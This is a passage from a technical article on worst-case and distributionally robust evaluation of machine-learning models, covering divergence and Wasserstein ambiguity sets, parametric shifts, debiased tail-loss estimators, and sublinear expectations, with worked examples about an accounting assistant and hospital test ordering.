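where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. To see why, write $r$ for the density ratio, which averages 1 under $P$. For any number $\eta$, the expected loss under $Q$ is $\eta + \mathbb{E}_P[r(\mu-\eta)]$. Dropping the negative terms and raising $r$ to its cap can only increase this, so the expression in braces is an upper bound. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the population from the rest, and $Q$ consists of that worst fraction. So $W_\alpha$ is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ tail, which is the conditional value-at-risk from finance, and a search over infinitely many distributions becomes a search over one number.

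If $Z$ is the kind of request and $\alpha$ is one half, then $\eta$ is 1% for model A, and the formula gives $1 + 2\,(0.25\times 3 + 0.05 \times 19) = 4.4$ percent. Working out A's worst mix by hand gives the same result.

An evaluator can also set a maximum acceptable loss and report how small a subpopulation can be before the system might exceed it. If the accounting firm tolerates a failure rate of 5%, A is acceptable on every mix that makes up at least 42.5% of the test population, and B is acceptable on mixes of any size.

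The choice of $Z$ matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$. The set is small when $Z$ is a single coarse attribute. If $Z$ is the whole case, both input and outcome, the set contains every reweighting under the cap, which Li and colleagues describe as the most conservative choice. For any $Z$, the set excludes new support, because reweighting cannot give probability to a case that had none. It also excludes changes in $\mu(Z)$. For example, if $Z$ is the kind of request and a new tax law makes both models fail on more tax questions, no distribution in the set will reflect the extra failures.

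### Balls in an f-divergence

The cap limits the density ratio separately for each value of $Z$. An f-divergence instead limits the total amount of reweighting. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(r)\big] \le \rho$$

where $r$ is again the density ratio. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, catalogue the common choices. The function $r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and $(r-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence. Both are infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to a case that $P$ rules out, so their balls contain no new support. The function $\tfrac12|r-1|$ gives total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 lets 5% of the probability move anywhere,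 including onto cases that the test never contained. An earlier review of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), uses the word "popping" for this and "suppressing" for the opposite, when a case from the test loses all its probability. Many researchers rule out popping by definition and keep only reweightings.

For the KL ball the worst case is

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[X] = \inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \gamma\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{X/\gamma}\big]\Big\}$$

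Half of this follows from a classical formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove. The formula implies that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[X]/\gamma - \log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{X/\gamma}]$ for every $\gamma > 0$. Rearranging gives an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[X]$ for each $\gamma$, and taking the infimum over $\gamma$ gives the tightest one. The distribution that attains it is $P$ with the probability of each case multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{X/\gamma}$, which grows exponentially with the loss.

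### Why these balls can't change a ranking of error rates

Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the ball contains every reweighting of individual cases (inputs together with their outcomes) within radius $\rho$. Hu and colleagues proved that the system with the lower average error then also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 100%. The proof below has the same first step as theirs but a shorter second step.

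Let $e$ be the system's average error, strictly between 0 and 1, and take any $Q$ in the ball. Replace the weights of all failed cases by their average, $r_1$, and the weights of all successes by theirs, $r_0$. The expected loss is still $e\,r_1$. Because $f$ is convex, averaging the weights can't increase the divergence, so the new distribution is also in the ball. The evaluator therefore only has to consider distributions with one weight for failures and one for successes. If $q = e\,r_1$ is the new error rate, the worst case is the largest $q$ for which

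$$d(q,e) = e\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{e}\right) + (1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right) \le \rho$$

This condition depends on the system only through $e$, so it makes no difference which requests the system fails on or whether they have anything in common.

It remains to show that a higher average error gives a higher worst case. Let $e' > e$ be the average error of a less accurate system, and let $q<1$ be the worst case of the more accurate one. If $q \le e'$, the less accurate system already fails at least that often with no reweighting, and a small reweighting makes it fail more. If $q > e'$, then $e'$ lies between $e$ and $q$, so $e' = (1-t)e + tq$ for some $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. All f-divergences are convex in their two arguments jointly, and $d(q,q)=0$, so

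$$d(q,e') \le (1-t)\,d(q,e) + t\,d(q,q) \le (1-t)\rho < \rho$$

The less accurate system reaches the error rate $q$ with some of the radius left over, so its worst case is higher than $q$.

With a KL radius of 0.1, the worst expected loss is about 12.6% for A, whose test average is 2.7%, and about 13.5% for B, whose test average is 3.1%. Both are more than four times the averages, and A's is still lower.

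Hu and his co-authors say this happens because nothing ties the weight of one case to that of another. They propose fixing the distribution within each group and letting only the groups' shares change. If the KL limit of 0.1 applies to the shares of the three kinds of request, A's worst expected loss is 5.0%, at a mix of about 57% look-ups, 26% drafting and 17% tax questions, and B's is 3.3%.

| What may change | Limit | Model A | Model B | Lower loss |
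|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of any individual case | Density ratio of 2 | 5.4% | 6.2% | A |
| Weight of any individual case | KL radius of 0.1 | 12.6% | 13.5% | A |
| Shares of the three kinds | Density ratio of 2 | 4.4% | 3.2% | B |
| Shares of the three kinds | KL radius of 0.1 | 5.0% | 3.3% | B |
| Shares of the three kinds | None | 20% | 5% | B |

In the χ² version, the difference comes from the standard deviation of the loss. Hu et al. find that, for a radius $\rho$ that isn't too large, the grouped worst case equals the average loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the loss across groups. That standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points for A and 0.4 for B, so B has the lower worst-case loss once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.011. Without groups, each loss is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which depends only on the average loss $e$.

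The same reversal occurs on real data. On Adult, a standard dataset, Hu's team compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to do well under changes in class shares. The ordinary classifier had the lower average error, 15.3% against 18.7%. But its worst-case error over class shares, with a KL radius of 0.5, was 30.4%, against 19.1% for the other. The team left out the ungrouped worst case because, by their theorem, it would have ranked the classifiers the same way as the average.

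The theorem covers only right-or-wrong losses. Suppose one model loses \$10 on 1% of requests and another loses \$1 on 12%. Their average losses are 10 cents and 12 cents per request. If any individual request may become up to 20 times likelier, their worst-case losses are \$2 and \$1, so the ranking reverses because the losses differ in size. When every failure counts the same, the worst-case ranking can differ from the average ranking only because of structure in the set.

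### Coherent risk measures

The same conclusion holds well beyond f-divergences, and the theory of coherent risk measures shows how far. Li and his co-authors state the axioms for such a measure as monotonicity, positive homogeneity, convexity (the score of a blend of two losses is at most the blend of their scores) and translation equivariance (adding a constant $c$ to every loss adds $c$ to the score). These are equivalent to the four axioms of a sublinear expectation. Convexity and positive homogeneity give subadditivity, because

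$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X+Y] = 2\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}\big[\tfrac12 X+\tfrac12 Y\big] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[X]+\overline{\mathbb{E}}[Y]$$

and subadditivity with positive homogeneity gives convexity back. Translation equivariance implies that a constant loss $c$ scores $c$. In the other direction, subadditivity and constant preservation give both $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X+c] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[X]+c$ and $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[X+c]-c$, so the two sides are equal. By the representation theorem, then, coherent risk measures and worst-case expectations are the same thing, apart from some continuity conditions.

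Some of these measures are also law-invariant, meaning the score depends only on how probable each size of loss is under the test distribution, not on which cases produce it. Measures defined by balls around the joint distribution have this property, but those defined by a list of hospitals generally don't. Li's team restates a known theorem that, in a continuous population, every law-invariant coherent measure (again under a continuity condition) can be computed from tail means by averaging $W_\alpha$ over $\alpha$ with some weighting and taking the highest result over a set of weightings.

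No law-invariant worst-case score can reverse a ranking by error rate. Suppose A fails less often than B, and a third system fails exactly as often as A but only on requests where B also fails. The third system has the same score as A by law invariance, and its score is no higher than B's by monotonicity, so A's score is no higher than B's. To rank B ahead of A, the evaluator has to supply information about which cases are likely to become common together.

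### Wasserstein balls

Reweighting the test cases cannot produce a photograph taken at an angle that the test never included. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with such photographs because it allows the cases themselves to change. The evaluator chooses a distance $c(z,\hat z)$ between cases. A transport plan pairs each test case $\hat z$ with one or more new cases $z$ so that the new cases follow $Q$. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance between paired cases that any plan achieves, and the ball contains every $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of $P$.

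If the loss $\ell$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance ($L$ is its Lipschitz constant), then taking expectations over the cheapest plan gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)\big] \le L\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(z,\hat z)\big] \le L\rho$$

So the worst case is at most the average plus the Lipschitz constant times the radius. If a receipt scanner's loss rises by at most 0.005 per degree of tilt, and new photographs differ from the test ones only by an average of 4 degrees, its average loss rises by at most 0.02. The exact worst case, under mild conditions, is

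$$\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,\hat z)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each test case, the supremum is the highest loss over all possible new cases after subtracting $\gamma$ times the distance from the test case.

The simple bound is useless for right-or-wrong losses, which can jump from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance. The exact formula still works, and it depends on how far each success is from the nearest failure. Suppose all of A's successes are one unit from a failure and all of B's are ten units away. A radius of 0.05 then turns 5% of A's cases into failures but only 0.5% of B's. Their scores become 7.7% and 3.6%, so the difference in distance reverses their ranking.

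According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around the observed data equals the sample average when the radius is zero, and the loss on the single worst case when the radius is as large as the greatest distance between any two possible cases. For intermediate radii, the worst distributions can look more natural than those from a divergence ball. In an example with uncertain demand from *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), the worst distribution in a ball based on Burg entropy (the KL divergence with its arguments swapped) had disconnected support, while the one in the Wasserstein ball was closer to what intuition suggests. Demand is a single number, so it has an obvious distance, but for many inputs, such as written requests, any choice of distance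 is debatable.

A Wasserstein ball can also miss ordinary shifts. If the share of tax questions doubles from 5% to 10%, 5% of the probability has to move from other kinds of request, which may be far from tax questions. A radius that is realistic for camera tilt could therefore exclude the rise in tax questions during a normal tax season.

### Moving one conditional distribution

In a hospital, the evaluator may expect doctors to order a blood test more or less often while the patients stay the same. Letting all the inputs vary would mix this up with changes in the patients. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, separate the two by splitting the variables into three parts: background variables $B$ whose distribution stays fixed, variables $W$ that may shift, and the rest, $V$. The test distribution factorises as

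$$P(B)\,P(W\mid B)\,P(V\mid W,B)$$

and the set replaces only the middle factor. For test ordering, $W$ records whether the doctor ordered the test and $B$ contains the patient information behind that decision. A diagnostic model may lean heavily on the result of the test, or on the mere fact that a doctor ordered it, and then do badly at a hospital with other habits.

To limit the shift, they take the worst subpopulation of fraction $\alpha$ whose distribution of $B$ matches that of the whole population. With $\mu(W,B)$ as the expected loss given both, the worst case is

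$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(B) + \frac1\alpha\big(\mu(W,B)-\eta(B)\big)_+\Big]$$

where $\eta(B)$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of $\mu$ among cases with the same $B$. This is the tail-mean formula applied separately to each type of patient and then averaged over types. In a real diagnostic task with $\alpha$ at 60%, the worst shift in all the inputs changed the age distribution substantially, whereas the worst shift in test ordering left it as it was.

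The set doesn't include changes in who falls ill or in what test results mean. It also can't include events that are missing from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency-department records can't show how a model would perform in an intensive care unit, where other things happen to patients.

Even a shift confined to one step can be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simple example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any $\alpha$ below 27%, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. At $\alpha = 20\%$, for instance, the density ratio is capped at 5, but five times 27% is more than 100%, so the cap no longer limits the shift.

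### Parametric shifts

Thams, Oberst and Sontag instead describe the shift with a few adjustable numbers. If $g(A,Y)$ is the log-odds that a patient of age $A$ and disease status $Y$ gets the test, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability, the shifted probability is

$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid A,Y) = \sigma\big(g(A,Y) + \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y\big)$$

The parameter $\delta_0$ changes the testing rate for healthy patients, and $\delta_1$ changes it for sick ones. In the simple case above, setting both to 1 raises the rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. A doctor could judge whether the new rates are plausible. The ambiguity set contains every $\delta$ up to a chosen length $\rho$. The evaluator can also limit the difference between $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, which excludes the absurd policy.

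Finding the exact worst $\delta$ is hard in general, because the expected loss can have several peaks. For small shifts, Thams's team approximates it by a quadratic:

$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \delta^\top v + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta\Big\}$$

Efficient algorithms can solve this version. The vector $v$ and the matrix $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at $\delta = 0$. If a single $\delta$ raises or lowers testing for all patients, $v$ is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients of the same age and disease status. If a model does worse on tested patients than on untested patients of the same age and disease status, $v$ is positive, and the expected loss at first rises as testing becomes more common.

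Thams's team tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic face images, with 31 adjustable probabilities for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The shifts they found with $\rho = 2$ lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A typical shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, made many other small changes, and lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. With $\rho = 8$, accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

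These sets leave out inputs that never occur in the original distribution and changes to any mechanism that the evaluator didn't think to vary. In the face example, attributes could become more or less common, but the pictures that go with a given combination of attributes stayed the same, so the set didn't cover a new type of camera. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence if the chosen shifts miss an important real one.

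### Reweighting and moving the data together

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow cases to change and to become more common at the same time. They also reverse the question, and ask for the smallest perturbation that raises the expected loss to a threshold $\tau$. Changing a test case $\hat z$ of weight 1 into a case $z$ of weight $w$ costs

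$$\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z) + \theta_2\,\phi(w)$$

where $d$ is a squared distance between inputs and $\phi$ is a divergence function such as $w\log w - w + 1$. The weights must average 1, and changing the outcome costs infinitely much. An infinite $\theta_1$ forbids moving cases and leaves only reweighting, and an infinite $\theta_2$ does the opposite. With the KL choice of $\phi$, the smallest cost is

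$$\sup_{h\ge0}\Big\{h\tau - \theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\theta_2}\max_z\big(h\,\ell(z)-\theta_1 d(z,\hat z)\big)\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

This criterion combines the exponential weights of the KL ball with the Wasserstein search for a nearby case with higher loss. A higher value means a more stable system. Because each case keeps its own outcome, the criterion doesn't cover outcomes that never occur in the test data, such as a disease that no test patient had.

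For right-or-wrong losses with moving forbidden, the formula reduces to $\theta_2$ times the KL divergence $d(\tau,e)$ from the proof above, so it again ranks systems by their average error. With a threshold of 10%, the divergence is 0.061 for A and 0.051 for B, so the formula rates A as more stable, even though a surge in tax questions would raise its error far more. With a finite $\theta_1$, the formula also depends on the distance from each success to the nearest failure, so it can rate B as more stable if B's successes are farther from its failures.

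## Estimating the worst case from one test set

The formulas for the worst case use a system's true failure rates, which evaluators can only estimate from a test set. A worst-case score is harder to estimate than an average because it uses fewer test cases and because it is the highest of several noisy estimates.

### Few tests behind the score

Suppose the developer of the accounting assistant runs 1,000 tests in the usual proportions, with 700 look-ups, 250 drafting requests and 50 tax questions. Model A's average failure rate then has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Its true failure rate on tax questions is 20%, but the estimate comes from only 50 tests and has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a measured rate of 10% or 30% would not be surprising. If no category's share can more than double, the worst case gives tax questions and drafting requests twice their usual weight.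 This doubles the effect of their sampling errors, and the worst-case estimate has a standard error of about 0.85 points.

A noisier score can still separate two models with fewer tests if the models differ more on it. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the 0.4-point gap between their averages has a standard error of 0.74, and the 1.2-point gap between their worst cases has a standard error of about 1.1 at the 40/50/10 mix. So 1,000 tests are too few to settle either ranking. The worst-case gap would reach two standard errors with about 3,300 tests, and the gap in averages with about 14,000.

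The developer can also change the mix of tests. With 225 look-ups, 550 drafting requests and 225 tax questions, and the results reweighted to the right shares, the standard error of A's worst case falls from 0.85 to 0.56, while that of its average rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. This takes little extra effort, but the developer has to know beforehand which kinds of request might be the problem.

### The highest of several noisy rates

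Suppose a system fails on exactly 5% of requests in each of 20 groups, and an evaluator runs 100 tests per group. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 9% on average. The evaluator would report one group as the worst even though all 20 have the same failure rate. Running four times as many tests would only halve the overestimate, and the highest measured rate would still be about 7% on average.

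This happens with any ambiguity set. If $\hat R_k$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss $R_k$ under the $k$-th distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat R_k\big] \ge \max_k R_k$$

because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the distribution that is really the worst, and that estimate is right on average. The highest block average that Cui and Chen take for time-ordered data is also a maximum of this kind.

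The bias differs between systems. Model B fails equally often on look-ups and drafting, but in a sample one of them will look worse by chance, and the estimated worst mix will give that task more weight. With 1,000 tests in the usual proportions, this raises B's score from 3.2% to about 3.5% on average. It adds almost nothing to A's score, because A's three failure rates are so far apart that chance rarely changes their order. The bias therefore penalises the model with more even failure rates, which is usually the one a worst-case score should favour.

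Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided evenly among 5 to 150 groups. All six measures of disparity they tested, including the gap between the best and worst groups, were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares disparities across 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore wrongly conclude that language matters more than age.

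The bootstrap, which recalculates a statistic on many random redraws of the observed cases, is the usual way to put an interval around an awkward statistic. It doesn't help here, because sampling noise already makes the observed rates too spread out and the redraws add more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. None of the intervals in 1,000 trials contained the true value of zero. Subtracting both sources of noise brought coverage to at least 93% in all four of their scenarios. However, that correction is for the variance, and the maximum has no equally simple one.

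An evaluator can avoid the upward bias by choosing the worst group on half of the tests and measuring its failure rate on the other half. In the example with 20 equal groups, this gives 5% on average. But if one group really is worse, the evaluator will sometimes choose a different one and get a result that is too low, so the estimate is biased downward.

Another option is to use data from other groups when estimating each group's mean. *SureMap* (2024) contrasts separate group means, which are noisy, with a pooled estimate that assigns the overall mean to every group. The pooled estimate has much lower variance but is biased unless all groups are alike. For model A, it would put the failure rate on tax questions at 2.7% instead of 20%, which defeats the purpose of a worst-case score. Regression on the groups' attributes is a compromise between the two. *A structured regression approach for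 evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

### Fitting the loss and averaging its tail

Li and colleagues also use regression, but without a list of groups. Their worst case is the mean of the highest $\alpha$ tail of $\mu(Z)$, the expected loss given the chosen attributes $Z$. The difficulty is that a test shows whether the system failed on one particular request, and never shows $\mu(Z)$, its failure rate on requests of that kind. Their method has two stages, fitting $\mu$ and then averaging its tail, which break down into these steps:

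1. Divide the test cases into $K$ equal parts, called folds, and set one aside. On the others, fit a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts a case's loss from its attributes with the smallest squared error. Any machine-learning method will do.
2. Find the cut-off $\hat q$ that separates the highest fraction $\alpha$ of the fitted losses from the rest. This step needs only attributes, so cheap unlabelled cases can help.
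3. On the $m$ cases set aside, average the tail of the fitted losses, using the formula for the tail mean.
4. Add a correction, which compares real losses with fitted ones in the tail.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the $K$ results. This is called cross-fitting.

For one fold, steps 3 and 4 give

$$\hat W_\alpha = \inf_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i \big(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta\big)_+\Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i:\,\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge \hat q}\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big)$$

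where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$.

For example, when $\alpha = 30\%$, Model A's worst 30% of requests are the tax questions and the drafting, where it fails 6.7% of the time. Suppose the fit puts the failure rate on tax questions at 14% instead of 20% and gets everything else right. The tail average is then 5.7%. On the cases set aside, real losses on tax questions exceed the fitted ones by 6 points on average. Tax questions make up a sixth of the tail, so the correction adds 1.0 point and brings the estimate back to 6.7%.

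Cross-fitting matters because a flexible model can memorise the losses it was fitted to. If the same cases were used for fitting and scoring, every failed request would look like a kind of request that always fails. A's score would then be 9.0%, the worst case when the evaluator can reweight individual cases. Scoring by that worst case always ranks systems by their average error rate.

### The confidence interval

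Statisticians call an estimator debiased if errors in the fitted parts affect it only through products of small errors. Li and colleagues prove that theirs is debiased and approximately normal in large samples. The fit may be fairly slow to improve: its largest error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$, but the error of the final score still shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The 95% interval is $\hat W_\alpha \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma_\alpha/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma_\alpha^2$ estimates

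$$\sigma_\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\operatorname{Var}\big[(\mu(Z)-q)_+\big] + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\mu(Z)\ge q\}\,(\ell-\mu(Z))\big]$$

The left-hand term comes from differences in expected loss within the tail, and the right-hand term comes from chance variation in individual cases. Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases contributes to either term, which partly offsets the factor $1/\alpha^2$. If losses in the tail vary about as much as $\alpha$ shrinks, $\sigma_\alpha^2$ grows roughly as $1/\alpha$, as it would for an average of $\alpha n$ cases.

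As an illustration, suppose a system's failure rate rises evenly from 0% on the shortest requests to 20% on the longest, and $Z$ is the length. With 1,000 tests:

| Subpopulation | Tests in it | True expected loss | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 points | 8% to 12% |
| Worst 20% | 200 | 18% | 2.7 points | 13% to 23% |
| Worst 5% | 50 | 19.5% | 5.6 points | 9% to 30% |

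The interval for the worst 5% includes the overall average, so 1,000 tests might not even show that the longest requests are a problem.

The theorem also requires that the expected loss vary smoothly around the cut-off. This condition fails when $Z$ has only a few values, such as three kinds of request, but then it is simpler to work from the group rates directly. To check convergence, Li and colleagues simulated a classification task in which the rule for the right answer flips for 5% of cases, with $\alpha$ at 30% and samples of 1,000 to 256,000. The estimates approached the true worst case as the sample grew. But the simulation apparently left out the correction term, so it gives little evidence of how well the correction and the interval work in small samples.

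The interval applies to one system, chosen before anyone looked at the scores. If a developer tries 20 equally good models whose scores each have an independent standard error of 0.85 points, the lowest score will be about 1.6 points too low on average. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives wider intervals for tail averages that hold for all candidate models at once, so the developer can choose a model after seeing the scores. A smaller tail amplifies both the sampling error and the error from the fitted models in those intervals.

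### Holding some variables fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues' set of distributions allows test ordering to change while the patient population stays the same. Estimating the worst case over this set requires fitting the expected loss $\hat\mu(W,B)$, where $W$ records the test order and $B$ the type of patient, and a cut-off $\hat\eta(B)$ that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ within each type. Fitting the cut-off is a quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of the mean.

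With the same cross-fitting as before, the score is the average over the cases set aside of

$$\hat\eta(B_i) + \frac1\alpha\big(\hat\mu(W_i,B_i)-\hat\eta(B_i)\big)_+ + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\hat h_i\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(W_i,B_i)\big)$$

where $\hat h_i$ is 1 if the fitted loss is at or above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. (The original paper writes $1-\alpha$ for the fraction called $\alpha$ here.) The interval again comes from the sample variance of the terms. When no variable is fixed, the cut-off is a single number and the estimator is nearly the same as that of Li and colleagues. The only differences are that the cut-off in the tail average comes from the other folds, and not from minimising over $\eta$ on the cases set aside, and that one fitted cut-off serves both parts of the formula.

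When a variable is yes-or-no, such as whether a test was ordered, the expected loss has only two values for each type of patient, so its percentiles jump from one value to the other. Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a random number between 0 and a small $\epsilon$ to each fitted loss, which changes the worst case by at most $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.00001 in their study of a sepsis model.

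### The dispute over debiasing

Li and colleagues argue that this estimator is not debiased. They say that if the cut-off is fitted separately, the estimator must be debiased for errors in the cut-off as well as in the expected loss, and that the earlier authors misapplied a method that Namkoong had published with Sookyo Jeong. They also object to the proof's citation of Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivatives of optimal values, because the formula contains no optimisation.

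The estimator's bias is easy to calculate directly. Consider the version with no fixed variables, and treat the fits as given. For every case at or above the cut-off, the fitted losses cancel, so the expected score is $\hat\eta + \frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[\hat h(\mu-\hat\eta)]$. Let $h$ mark the true worst fraction $\alpha$. Since $h$ averages exactly $\alpha$, the true worst case equals $\hat\eta + \frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[h(\mu-\hat\eta)]$ whatever $\hat\eta$ is. Subtracting gives

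$$\text{bias} = \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat h-h)(\mu-\hat\eta)\big]$$

If the fits are good, $\hat h$ and $h$ differ only for cases whose expected loss is close to the cut-off. There are few such cases, and $\mu-\hat\eta$ is small for each. The bias is therefore a product of two small numbers, which is what debiasing is meant to achieve. The same argument applies within each type of patient.

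In the example where failures rise with length, the correct cut-off for the worst 20% is a failure rate of 16%. Using 15% instead biases the score by 0.13 points and using 15.5% biases it by 0.03, so halving the error in the cut-off cuts the bias to a quarter.

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, had already proved the corresponding result for an estimator of the same form. He studied the people whom a policy helps least or harms most, treated the cut-off as a separately fitted quantity, and obtained valid intervals. So the objection to citing Danskin's theorem seems fair, but the conclusion that the estimator is not debiased seems wrong. Ordinary calculus is enough to show that the derivative in the disputed proof is zero.

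The accused authors don't appear to have replied. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) still use the 2021 method and refer readers to the 2021 paper for details. Their article came out less than five months after the preprint containing the charge, so they may not have seen the preprint.

### When the fit smooths over rare failures

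A more serious weakness of both estimators is that they miss high-loss cases that the fit leaves out of the tail. Debiasing doesn't remove this weakness, because the correction uses only the cases that the fit has placed in the tail. For model A with $\alpha$ at 25%, the true worst quarter consists of all the tax questions and four-fifths of the drafting, with an expected loss of 7.2%. If the fit smooths the failure rate on tax questions down to 3%, below drafting's 4%, the selected quarter contains only drafting and the score is 4%. The test set contains failed tax questions, but neither the tail average nor the correction includes them.

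Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that regularisation, which stops a fit from following noise, can also flatten a rare region of high loss, so the estimated worst case for small subpopulations will be too low unless the dataset is large. More data may not be enough if the chosen family of fits can't represent a sharp peak in the loss. The error bounds that Li and colleagues give for finite samples include $2/\alpha$ times the typical distance between the true expected loss and the best fit in the family. At $\alpha = 5\%$, a distance of one percentage point allows an error of up to 40 points. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound guarantees little accuracy for small subpopulations when the fit is poor.

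Apart from sampling noise, a bad fit can make the corrected score too low but not too high. Whichever cases the fit selects, they form a subpopulation of size $\alpha$, so their true expected loss can't be higher than that of the worst such subpopulation. Kallus proves the same result for treatment effects, with the direction reversed, so an estimate that shows harm to some subgroup remains valid even with a crude fit. Here, a high score still indicates a real weakness, but a low score may only reflect a poor fit, which is a problem for a developer who wants reassurance. Trying several fits and taking the highest score helps, but it brings back some of the upward bias of a maximum.

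No choice of fit helps if the failures aren't in the data. If a system makes a disastrous error on one request in 2,000, about 61% of test sets with 1,000 cases will contain no example of it. The test set might also include requests without their outcomes, as when an accounting firm learns of mistakes only from customers who complain. Mansouri gives an example in which outcomes are known for a quarter of cases, half of them 0 and half 1. A model that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 are then each wrong in half of the known cases. If the hidden outcomes are all 1, the expected loss on the worst half of the population is 100% for the first model and 25% for the second. If they are all 0, the two figures are swapped.

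Even unlimited data of the same kind can't settle that comparison. Mansouri therefore has the evaluator state how far the odds of an outcome may differ between hidden and observed cases, and calculates the range of tail losses consistent with that limit. Uncovering some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range, by an amount that depends heavily on which ones are chosen. An experiment with loan repayments uncovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes, starting with those that would narrow the range most for their cost. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

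## Averages over time when the distribution keeps changing

A test set is a single batch of results, but a deployed system produces a new result with every request, and the mix of requests may change from day to day. Suppose the accounting assistant's daily failure rate can be anywhere from 1% to 5%, and nobody knows how it will move within that range. The classical law of large numbers describes where a running average ends up when every observation comes from the same distribution. Besides giving axioms for a single worst-case expectation, Peng's theory covers repeated observations whose distribution may change at every step.

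### Identical distribution and independence

In Peng's sense, two observations $X$ and $Y$ are identically distributed if $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[\varphi(X)] = \overline{\mathbb{E}}[\varphi(Y)]$ for every bounded continuous function $\varphi$. In practice, this means they have the same range of possible distributions, though their actual distributions may differ. For example, a request on a day with a 1% failure rate and one on a day with a 5% rate are identically distributed if either day's rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 5%.

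$Y$ is independent of $X$ if, for every such function of the pair,

$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}[\varphi(X,Y)] = \overline{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}[\varphi(x,Y)]_{x=X}\Big]$$

The inner expectation fixes $X$ at a value $x$ and takes the worst case over $Y$. The outer expectation then takes the worst case over $X$. So the range of distributions for $Y$ has to be the same whatever the value of $X$, but the distribution within that range can depend on $X$. If customers discover a weak spot on Monday and tell their colleagues, Tuesday's failure rate may rise to 5% without violating independence, because 5% is within the range. Independence would fail if Monday's events could push the rate to 8%, which is outside it.

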